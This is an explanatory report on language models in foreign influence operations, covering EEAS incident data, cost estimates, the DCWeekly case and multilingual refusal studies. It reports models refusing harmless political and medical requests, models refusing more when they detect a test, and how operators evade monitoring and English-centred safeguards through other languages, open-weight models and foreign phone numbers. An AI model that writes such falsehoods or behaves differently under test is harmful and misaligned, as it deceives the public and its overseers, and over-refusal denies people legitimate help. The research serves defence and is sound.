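# Using language models to produce propaganda and misinformation in countries under foreign information pressure

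## Influence operations and the countries they target

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or politics that hides who is behind it or uses deceptive means. Governments, parties and hired firms ran such operations long before the internet, through planted newspaper stories and front organisations, and in the 2010s they began using fake social media accounts. Much of the work is writing. Since the early 2020s, operators have been able to use language models for a good part of it, because these systems are trained on text and can write, translate and rewrite on request. This matters especially in places such as Moldova, Ukraine, Taiwan and the Central African Republic, where foreign states or their contractors keep trying to sway politics and once needed people who could write like locals.

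### The terms

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence an audience, whether or not the message is true and whoever sends it. A hundred fake accounts posing as Moldovans to spread a true story would count. Propaganda, which is material made to promote a political cause, can also be true, false or misleading. Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, and it becomes disinformation when the person spreading it knows it is false or misleading.

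European officials also use the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, describes it as "a mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that threatens political processes. The actor responsible may be a state, a private group or a proxy. This definition is also based on conduct, so a campaign can qualify without making false claims.

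In a collection of guides for investigators from the Carnegie Endowment (2022), Harpre Ke retraced the path of a COVID-19 rumour for Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. The earliest version the group found was a post of 10 March 2020 on the Chinese platform WeChat, in which a Wuhan doctor likened severe COVID-19 to SARS and AIDS combined. A later version, in the traditional characters that Taiwanese readers use, attributed the comparison to doctors at National Taiwan University Hospital, and the hospital denied it. English and Indonesian translations of the Taiwanese version then spread on Facebook.

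Whoever swapped the hospitals presumably knew the new source was invented, which makes that version disinformation. A worried Indonesian who passed on the same words was spreading misinformation. Ke also classed the original post as disinformation, assuming that nobody makes so specific a claim by accident. That classification seems less certain, because a doctor might honestly have drawn the comparison. Calling the whole affair propaganda, an influence operation or FIMI would require knowing the motive and whether anyone organised it, and Ke's team could only guess at the motive.

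### Where the pressure falls

A country is under foreign information pressure when a stronger state has a stake in its politics and runs covert campaigns to influence them over many years. Some features of a country make these campaigns easier. A shared language removes the need for translation. The EEAS found that Ukrainians often encounter Russian-language material meant to cause war fatigue. Speakers of a minority language may have few news sources of their own. Small newsrooms cannot check every claim, and imitation news sites have less competition where there are few real ones. In close elections, a small shift in opinion is more likely to change the result.

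Armenia has several of these features. Moscow regards the country as part of its sphere of influence, while the Armenian government has been gradually moving closer to the European Union. The EEAS dates the first attacks on Armenia by Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, to April 2025, more than a year before the country's June 2026 election. Storm-1516 shifted more of its output to Moldova as that country's September 2025 election approached, then returned to Armenia. Across the elections it studied, the EEAS found that Russian operators began discrediting leaders months ahead, turned to domestic disputes during the campaign, and attacked the integrity of the vote in the final weeks.

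The EEAS recorded 540 FIMI incidents in 2025, involving about 43,000 pieces of content and 10,500 channels. It defines an incident as an action by one or more actors with specific objectives and an intent to deceive. Analysts identify incidents from the content and the techniques behind it, and several related incidents can make up a campaign. A single incident may be one forged video or a burst of posts across many accounts.

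Ukraine was a target in 112 incidents, France in 107, Moldova in 94 and Germany in 71. Moldova, with fewer than three million people, was targeted almost as often as France. The United States was a target in 51 incidents, the United Kingdom in 36 and Armenia in 18. Côte d'Ivoire, the only country in sub-Saharan Africa among the top fifteen, had 13. The fifteen figures add up to 599, so one incident can be counted for several countries.

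The EEAS calls its data a selective sample and does not monitor every region or language, so the absence of Taiwan and the Central African Republic from the top fifteen is weak evidence that they are targeted less. About 88% of the content came from X, partly because X gives researchers easier access to data than other platforms do. Much of the material against the Moldovan and Armenian leaders appeared in Western European languages, so content counted as targeting Moldova did not necessarily reach Moldovans. The EEAS infers that the people who made this material also wanted to lower the two countries' standing elsewhere in Europe.

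Artificial intelligence featured in 147 of the 540 incidents, or 27%. In 2024 it featured in 41, about 8% of a sample that EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's project for exposing disinformation, puts at 505. The count includes cloned voices, generated pictures and synthetic video as well as text, so it is a poor measure of language models alone. It probably also misses cases, since a competent machine-written article may show no sign of its origin.

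### Who runs them

The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed but noted signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. These percentages cannot be used to rank sponsors worldwide, because the EEAS is the diplomatic service of the EU, which is in dispute with both governments, and its analysis focuses on those two as sponsors.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The American broadcaster WDBO counted nine influence cases among them, originating in Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. Knowing where an operation originated does not establish which government, if any, ordered it. Goldstein and colleagues cite Iranian agents who infiltrated small Israeli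 WhatsApp groups, and domestic campaigns in Tanzania and Brazil.

Private firms complicate attribution further because they work for whoever pays. The EEAS found a network of fake accounts on X that boosted both the Russia-aligned Operation Overload and the China-aligned Spamouflage. Its analysts took this as a sign that different customers had hired the same supplier.

The United States has also run covert influence operations. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes a military operation that ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021. Soldiers and contractors at a base in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos online and disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, the first available in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, most of them centred on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". A parallel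 effort in Central Asia and the Middle East played on fears that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. At least six senior State Department officials had objected. A senior defence official later acknowledged the secret propaganda against the vaccine but gave no details.

The posts mixed a true statement, that the virus first emerged in China, with a false one, that Chinese protective equipment and vaccines were fake. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. The campaign met the EEAS's definition of FIMI as clearly as Russian operations do, and it took place before the public had access to chatbots.

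### The stages, and where a model comes in

Investigators borrow from military planning the idea of a "kill chain", a series of steps that an attack has to complete. A defender can stop the attack at any of them. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) sets out DISARM, a four-phase framework (plan, prepare, execute and assess) used by the EEAS and other European bodies. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Online Operations Kill Chain* (2023) applies similar reasoning to operations ranging from election interference to scams.

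The jobs in an influence operation follow a rough sequence. A planner chooses an audience and a grievance. Writers produce articles, posts and comments, and translators put them into the local language and, if they are good, into local idiom. Others set up accounts and websites for the material, then distribute it through their own networks or paid influencers. Finally, the contractor reports the results to the client.

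A language model can help with each of these jobs. It can summarise a country's political quarrels for the planner, draft and translate the text, and invent a life story for a fake account. During distribution it can reply to real users, and afterwards it can write up the results. It is best suited to writing and translation, and the EEAS saw operators use AI tools mostly to produce text and pictures and to rephrase or translate other people's articles. A model cannot supply an audience, or the web domains, phone numbers and servers that the accounts depend on. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes operators who combine models with ordinary websites and social media accounts and seldom keep to one platform.

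The last stage deserves some suspicion because, as Goldstein and colleagues note, intelligence agencies have a history of inflating the impact of their operations for bureaucratic gain. Contractors hoping for renewal have much the same motive.

How much an outsider can see depends on how the operator gets the model. A hosted model runs on its maker's computers. The maker can train it to refuse certain requests, and can also look for misuse and close accounts. Social networks notice an operation once posts circulate, whereas Anthropic, in the words WDBO quotes, "may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built". Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own machines. The maker then can't see how the model is used, and the operator can train it further on any material they choose.

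Operators have been able to use a company's hosted model or download one and run it themselves almost from the start. Goldstein and colleagues record that in 2022 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a service, while the Russian company Yandex put a large Russian-language model online for anyone to download. Reports by model companies therefore cover only operators who used a service the company could monitor and were caught. These reports cannot show how many others use downloaded models.

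### Measuring how far an operation has spread

Operators publish a lot of material that nobody reads, so investigators need a way to tell minor operations from urgent threats. Ben Nimmo, a researcher who has tracked influence operations since 2014, proposed one in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020) and revised it for the Carnegie Endowment's collection. It has six categories, based on how many communities and platforms the material has reached.

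| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that post a single message and retweet only one another |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Venezuela picked up its posts |
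| 4 | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article on Starbucks that included two tweets from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm |
| 5 | Amplification by a celebrity or politician | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked online |
| 6 | Action in the real world, or a credible risk of it | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by an operation called Indian Chronicles |

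The categories suit single moments better than whole operations. One Spamouflage video was posted by a Facebook page with no followers and a cluster of other accounts, and stayed in Category 2. Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted another to 1.7 million followers, which put it in Category 5. Nimmo also states that the scale measures potential impact. A message has to reach people to influence them, but it may reach them without having any effect.

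*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that seek virality but not for those that build relationships, such as the commercial service Anthropic exposed in April 2025, which ran fake personas for clients. A persona that spends months befriending forty people in a local group would rate Category 1 no matter how well it succeeded.

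### What researchers expected in 2023

Goldstein and colleagues at OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory published their forecast in January 2023, after holding a workshop with 30 specialists in October 2021. They judged with high confidence that language models would be useful to propagandists, but declined to say exactly how.

They expected changes in actors, behaviour and content. Cheaper text would draw in more actors and favour firms that sell propaganda services. Campaigns would grow, and expensive tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before taking it to others, would become cheaper. Chatbots might also argue with people individually. Models would help most with content when propagandists knew little of the target's language or culture. They would also make operations harder to detect, because investigators had often found them by spotting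 the same text posted under many names.

The evidence was thin but suggestive. A Harvard medical student submitted machine-written comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. In another experiment, researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often, and on others the response rates were indistinguishable.

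One of the "critical unknowns" the forecasters listed was when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six weeks before the report came out. The forecast about detection has proved partly right. The EEAS describes a network of about twelve websites with ties to Chinese state media that used AI to paraphrase and translate official articles to hide their origin. It says the operators left the model's error messages and their own prompts on the published pages.

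Goldstein and colleagues also expected models to work best on people whose languages were common in the training data. Most of the leading models they listed in 2022 had English, Chinese, Korean or Russian as their main language. By that reasoning, propagandists could already easily target Russian speakers in Moldova with these models, but not speakers of Sango, the national language of the Central African Republic.

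## What a language model saves an operator

Language models write drafts for almost nothing, but an operator who cares how the posts read still has to pay someone to check them. The saving therefore depends mostly on how quickly reviewers work and how many drafts they reject.

### The cost of a usable post

Suppose a human writer costs *h* per post. Generating a draft with a model costs *g*, reviewing it costs *r*, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable, perhaps after a light edit. The operator needs 1/*p* drafts on average for each usable post and pays *g* + *r* for every draft, so a usable machine post costs

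(*g* + *r*) / *p*

The model is cheaper than the writer when this comes to less than *h*, which happens when *p* exceeds (*g* + *r*)/*h*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that writing a post by hand (*h*) costs 1.00, reviewing a model's draft (*r*) costs 0.20, and generating the draft (*g*) costs almost nothing. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 0.20/0.5 = 0.40, and the operator saves 60%. The model is cheaper as long as more than one draft in five is usable.

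In a language with few native writers, those writers can charge more. Reviewers can too, because they must read the language well to judge a draft. The last two rows of this table, whose figures are also invented, triple both costs.

| Case | Human post (*h*) | Review (*r*) | Usable share (*p*) | Usable machine post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of writers, capable model | 1.00 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.40 |
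| Scarce writers, capable model | 3.00 | 0.60 | 50% | 1.20 |
| Scarce writers, weak model | 3.00 | 0.60 | 15% | 4.00 |

The break-even point is still one usable draft in five, but a capable model now saves 1.80 per post instead of 0.60. With a weak model, the operator pays for almost seven reviews per usable post and would spend less by hiring the writer.

An operator could avoid the expensive reviewer by having someone check a machine translation of each draft. Each review might then cost 0.20 again, but the checker would miss awkward phrasing in the original. If the checker passed 50% of all drafts and native readers would accept only 15% of all drafts, at least 70% of the published posts would sound wrong to their intended readers.

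### Musser's estimate from Russian wages

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses the same formula with different symbols. A human-written post costs the hourly wage divided by the number of posts a person writes in an hour. Reviewing a post costs the same wage divided by the number a person reviews in an hour. If people review α times as fast as they write, and the model's fee is negligible, the model saves money once *p* exceeds 1/α. With the invented numbers above, α is 5.

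Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about two Russian troll farms, the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z. A human-written post cost 44 cents on average. Musser had no measurements of α for propagandists and borrowed a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers using code-completion tools. The results come from 10,000 random draws across these ranges.

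On average, the model became worthwhile once 25% of its drafts were usable, with 95% of the estimates between 12% and 51%. Uncertainty about α caused nearly all of that spread. If 75% of drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, a little over two-thirds of its writing costs, although the estimates ranged from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

That is not much money for a state. The saving is about 30 cents a post, and a campaign of 10,000 posts aimed at a small country would save about $3,000 at that rate. Few campaigns are large enough to save millions. By Musser's count, only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had more than ten million posts in the takedown data that Twitter released for late 2018 to 2021.

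Writing may also be a small part of what an operation pays for. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams et al., 2025) puts the Internet Research Agency's team at 400 people and its output around the 2016 American election at almost 1,000 items a week, or two to three per person. Either the count omits most of what the staff posted, or they spent most of their time on work other than writing.

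Musser also estimated how much an operator's costs rise when a model's maker looks for misuse. Each time the maker closes an account, a worker spends half an hour to two hours setting up another, at an average cost of $6.84. If the maker catches one draft in a thousand, this adds less than a cent per draft. If it catches four in a hundred, this adds about 27 cents, which is enough to make the operator return to human writers.

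That result assumes the operator has no other model it can use. If an open-weight model works 90% as well as the hosted one, the operator will switch to it once the hosted model's maker catches about two drafts in a thousand. Monitoring would then cost the operator less than $250,000 over ten million posts.

Some of these inputs are now out of date. OpenAI charged $0.00006 per token (a word or part of one) for GPT-4, or about a quarter of a cent for a short post. But lower fees make little difference, because people's time is the main expense. Even with a fee of zero, Musser's average break-even share would fall only from about 25% to about 20%.

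Musser thought most operators would keep a person checking the drafts, but that assumption now looks less secure. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, for *The New York Times*, that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run crude campaigns with minimal human involvement. The campaigns used Chinese open-weight models to power agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. The reporters relied on security researchers and on American officials who spoke anonymously. Without review, the cost of a post falls to *g*, but the unusable drafts get published along with the rest.

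In a paper published in August 2023, Musser also doubted that propagandists would adopt language models quickly, because deepfakes had remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the tools to make them existed. A Russian-linked news site started using a language model in September 2023.

### DCWeekly before and after

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and a professional template. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Its everyday articles were mostly cover for fabricated stories about Ukrainian corruption. One of these stories claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it.

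For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) downloaded DCWeekly's archive before the exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. They could date the switch because the site's way of copying changed abruptly on 20 September. Before then, they could trace every article to another outlet, usually The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, or the Russian broadcaster RT. The text was identical except that DCWeekly sometimes replaced the source's name with its own. From 20 September the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story published elsewhere the same day. One article from that first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

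After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during an earlier, busier period. The researchers used that period as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not see the operation's budget or staffing, and they cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time.

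The cost formula fits DCWeekly badly, because the site had been copying articles rather than paying writers, and a model could hardly make copying cheaper. The model did let the operators use articles they could not have copied unchanged, such as Russian-language reports from state media and Fox News stories that lacked the slant they wanted. Notes the model left in published articles show that the operators asked for cynicism about NATO and sympathy for Republicans. The operators also had the model score other outlets' stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

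To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical method that divides the vocabulary into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each. They then calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it.

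This shows only that individual articles mixed more topics, though the researchers took it as evidence of broader coverage. A site with 28 articles, each on a different single topic, would score zero on this measure. The wider choice of sources seems better evidence of broader coverage.

The articles' emphasis shifted between June and October, according to a separate classifier that scored how strongly each one concerned a given subject. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October might have explained the increase for guns, but both increases remained after the researchers accounted for discussion of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators had intended the shift.

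They then tested whether the articles had become less convincing. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the credibility of the website. Both sets of articles raised agreement substantially above the baseline, in line with earlier experiments on machine-written propaganda. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants rated the site's credibility practically the same for both sets.

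The older articles came from established partisan outlets, so the model was being compared with people who write such material professionally. But it wrote in English, the language with the most training text, for a site that posed as American. A model writing for a Romanian or Sango site might produce far fewer usable drafts. The study also has no data on what the operators spent, so it cannot supply values for the formula. The operators evidently liked the method, because similar sites appeared within months, and the later network of imitation news sites that researchers call CopyCop also used models to rewrite articles.

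### Small models on an operator's own machines

DCWeekly's operators relied on a model whose maker could have cut off their access. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether an operator could work without depending on such a company. It used four small models: open-weight ones from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser. The paper describes the hardware only as "commodity", meaning ordinary equipment anyone can buy, and does not give the cost of generating a reply.

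Each model wrote short English replies to 180 Reddit debates in the voices of eight political characters, from far left to far right. In one round it answered the original post, and in the other it argued against a comment that had changed the poster's mind. The two rounds produced 11,520 replies in total. A locally run copy of Qwen then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the character's style, tone and politics.

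The median scores were between 4.1 and 4.3 and differed little between models. Arguing made the far-left and far-right characters more extreme. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of their direct replies counted as extreme, compared with 69% to 85% of their rebuttals. The judge found no refusals.

These results are weaker than they look. No human rated the replies, so a high score means only that one small model rated another's imitation highly. Qwen also scored its own replies, although these got the lowest scores for fidelity. One of the debates was about whether the chicken or the egg came first, so the absence of refusals is little evidence of how the models would respond to a request to defame a named politician. The models also often missed the target length, and even the best came within 20% of it in only 59% of its rebuttals.

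Olejnik concludes that small groups and even individuals can now fully automate propaganda production. An automatic judge would push *r* towards zero, but *p* would then be the share of drafts that satisfies a model. That may be good enough in English, but in a language that the judge handles badly, the operator has the same problem as with the cheap checker. Olejnik also suggests that such consistent characters might make an operation easier to detect, but the experiment included no human accounts for comparison.

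The paper argues that covert operators have good reason to avoid hosted models, but many have used them anyway. Anthropic found employees and contractors of Russian state media using Claude. It also found users working within or for three Iranian propaganda institutions, who used foreign phone numbers to get around a block on access from Iran. Musser had guessed that propagandists would choose whatever was easiest to start using, even if it wasn't the cheapest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used several models.

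### Volume, translation, tailoring and office work

The formula covers savings on volume, which are the easiest to see. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed well-documented operations for Graphika, a company that investigates influence campaigns. The operations had begun producing more content, faster, but its quality was still low, with poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and instructions to the model left in published articles. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that generative AI can raise quality as well as quantity.

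Both could be right, because *p* depends on what an operator is willing to publish. A model can improve the prose of someone who writes bad English. But some operators have published articles with instructions left in the text, which anyone who read them first would notice, so these operators evidently review very little and use the model only to publish more.

Translation probably matters more in small countries, where an operator may have nobody who can write the language. The Iranian users that Anthropic identified turned government intelligence bulletins into content in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to cover 20 languages. Graphika found a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts, very probably located in China, that republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in languages including French, Spanish and Vietnamese. Its summaries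 were flowery and full of emojis, and some pictures still showed CGTN's logo.

An operator can use a language model to adapt the message as well as the language to each audience. According to Anthropic, a contractor with links to Russia took material from Telegram channels and used Claude to write articles in Latin American Spanish for the state outlet Sputnik. The contractor also supplied material to a supposedly independent Telegram channel that presented the Kremlin's arguments as local commentary. A French advertising agency had the model rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A human writer could do any of this, but would have to start again for each new audience.

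Some of the labour saved is on tasks besides writing posts. The Iranian users had Claude write campaign plans, manuals and ministerial documents, including plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thinks they would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably based in China, whose users generated comments and cartoons about American technology policy. These users also had ChatGPT edit their work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media.

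These savings make it cheaper to start a firm that sells influence services. A firm that once needed translators, writers and a project manager to take on its first client may now need one or two people. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, which detects disinformation, said that "a lot more firms" could now offer such services. Alethea has a commercial interest in a growing threat, but Goldstein and colleagues had predicted the same in 2023.

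### Accounts, audiences and local knowledge

Musser's figures leave out the fake accounts, which often cost more to maintain than the posts cost to write. Agents are starting to take on some of this work. Those that Frenkel and colleagues describe opened their own accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. But a new account has no followers or history, so readers have little reason to believe what it posts.

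A language model can write a story, but the operator still has to find an audience for it. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded from public engagement figures that operations using AI still reached few real users. Storm-1516 gets around this problem by recruiting influencers who already have followers. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the DCWeekly study, explained that the operation invents a story, puts it online and then uses influencers to spread it among people inclined to believe it.

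Russian state media already had their own channels, but the audience for a given item could still be small. Anthropic traced some of Claude's output to an RT broadcast and to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

Writing propaganda also takes local knowledge, and a model may supply only some of it. Musser expected models to avoid the mistranslated idioms that used to expose foreign operators, but thought they might still struggle to sound like members of a small community. Someone also has to know which local disputes are worth joining. One of the Russian state-media users was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who gave Claude local news, polls and opposition posts and presumably knew which of them would cause trouble. An operator without such an editor can ask a model to summarise Moldovan politics, but may not be able to tell whether the summary is any good.

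## Whether models refuse to write falsehoods in smaller languages

Developers train language models to refuse some harmful requests, but mostly in English. A model may therefore write an article in Nepali or Yoruba that it would refuse to write in English. Tests published in 2026 found such gaps in many models, though most of them were small or already old.

### Why English refusals may not carry over

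Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests and suitable responses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledges that this training rarely happens outside English and, where it does, covers only a few widely used languages. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so a company may never learn that its model complies with harmful requests in one of the others.

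*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training only in English did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Training carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, so Ukrainian might benefit from safety training in Polish or Russian, but Sango has no widely used relative. English training may carry over poorly because models represent harm differently across languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only a weak connection between requests in other languages and the models' internal representation of harm in English, though this evidence is correlational.

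Requests for false news are also harder to recognize than requests for bomb-making instructions, which are harmful in any country. An article about a minister's resignation is harmful only if the minister has not resigned, and a model with little information about the country cannot tell. Training data also contains few examples of fake news. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) found that fake news made up 0.33% of the examples in seven safety datasets, compared with 4.20% for toxic content.

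### The GlobalLies experiment

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests in eight languages. Their dataset, GlobalLies, released in April 2026, draws on false claims that spread in 2025 in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. For each region, an author from that region collected 50 to 60 claims that fact-checkers had found to be false. One claim was that an HPV vaccine developed in Nigeria causes infertility.

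The researchers rewrote each claim as a request for an article presenting it as fact. They translated every request into English, and from English into Turkish, Urdu, Igbo, Nepali, Farsi, French and Arabic. This gave 440 requests in each of eight languages, or 3,520 responses per model. The two main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024. A native speaker of each language marked whether each response complied or refused. On an initial sample of 100, the annotators agreed 97% of the time.

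The misinformation generation rate is the share of requests that a model complied with, calculated for each pair of language and region. A rate of 1.00 means the model wrote every article. Each pair has only about 55 requests, so a single response changes the rate by almost 0.02.

The models generally wrote the requested false articles least often in English. For claims about Nigeria, Llama wrote 69% of the articles in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali. In Nepali, it wrote more than 97% whichever region the claims concerned. For claims about Cameroon, GPT-4o wrote 77% in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu, and it often wrote 100% in Urdu for other regions too. Both models wrote false articles about the United States less often, but Llama still wrote 68% of those requested in English.

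Some of this compliance probably reflects a lack of information about the claims, which spread after OpenAI and Meta first released the two models. That does not easily explain the gap between languages, though, since each model received the same claims in all eight. The researchers also gave Llama 400 true claims, and it wrote nearly all of those articles, so it was not simply reluctant to write news in English.

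GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in the other seven languages, although Igbo had the least training text. Khan and colleagues suggest that this model tends to refuse when its knowledge is poor. *HealMed* (2026) offers slight support: GPT-4o declined eight of 400 harmless medical questions in Zulu and six of 400 in Swahili, but none in English. This pattern in Igbo does not seem to extend to other models. In *LSR* (2026), which used only 14 requests per language, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and about 50% in Igbo.

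Khan and colleagues then replaced the places, people and organisations in their requests with others from 195 countries and collected 669,280 responses from Llama. This time they also used Llama to judge the responses, as its labels had matched the human ones 89.9% of the time in the first experiment. In English, the rate ranged from 63% to 83% across countries, with Australia near the bottom at 65% and Eswatini at the top. It tended to be higher for countries that score lower on the United Nations' Human Development Index, but the correlation was −0.35, so the index accounts for only about an eighth of the variation between countries.

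The larger run casts doubt on the idea that English is always the safest language. When the request named a country, the rate was 77% in English, 74% in Urdu, 70% in French and 62% in Farsi. The judge's mistakes may explain part of these differences, because native speakers did not label these responses. A language's rate was also not significantly related to its share of a large multilingual collection of web text.

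When asked for falsehoods about named politicians, Llama complied with 58% of requests in English, compared with 78% in Nepali and 84% in Turkish. That difference could matter in an election, when operators often try to discredit particular candidates.

### Filters and fact-checking

A company can also screen requests with a separate model before they reach the main one. Khan and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, which labels requests as safe or unsafe. The first two rarely flagged more than a tenth of the false claims in any language. The third, which has a category for defamation, flagged 43% in English and 50% in Urdu but only 9% in Igbo. It tended to miss claims that defamed nobody, such as a false statement about employment figures.

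In one experiment, a model had to search the web and check each claim before writing. It wrote up to 53% fewer false articles, but the system also blocked many true ones because it often failed to find confirmation. The checks tended to work best when the model searched in the language of the region concerned. Accuracy in Igbo stayed low throughout, so requiring fact-checks could make a model less useful to an honest Igbo journalist.

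### Other languages and newer models

Most tests in other languages cover many kinds of harmful requests, and only a small part of them involve propaganda. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four older open-weight models on 100 requests in English and Somali. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covered Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people checked the responses. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examined Indian languages, including Kannada. The requests differ between studies, so the two percentages in each row can be compared only with each other.

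| Model | Refused in English | Refused in the other language | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 90% | Hausa, about 40% | *LSR*, March 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | Somali, 7% | *SomaliBench Eval*, May 2026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | Somali, 60% | *SomaliBench Eval*, May 2026 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% | Yoruba, 1% | *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, October 2026 |
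| Qwen3-32B | 81% | Kannada, 64% | *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, October 2026 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | Kannada, 93% | *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, October 2026 |

The last row shows that the gap can be in the opposite direction. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also found that models refused more when told explicitly in the prompt that they were being tested. With that cue, Qwen3-32B refused 92% of harmful requests in English and 89% in Kannada, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to about 3. A safety test that a model can recognise as a test could therefore miss most of the difference between languages.

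The best figures for newer models come from tests in English. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models claims taken from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets and asked for social media posts promoting them. They used only claims that would do serious harm if people believed them, and excluded any that an automated fact-check had rated true. They counted a model as complying if its post repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse.

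In July 2026, compliance was 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13% for Claude Opus 5, 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 64% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 91% for Ministral 14B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral. GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post, but in 35% of cases it removed most or all of what made the claim harmful. Newer models were not always safer, since Opus 5's predecessor had complied only about 3% of the time.

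A model may refuse to write about a political subject for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is false. Some of the low scores came from general caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced acceptable posts for only 70% of harmless political claims, partly because it added advice about journalism. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, wrote posts for 96% of harmless claims but only 18% of well-founded claims critical of China, such as the claim that Taiwan is in practice independent.

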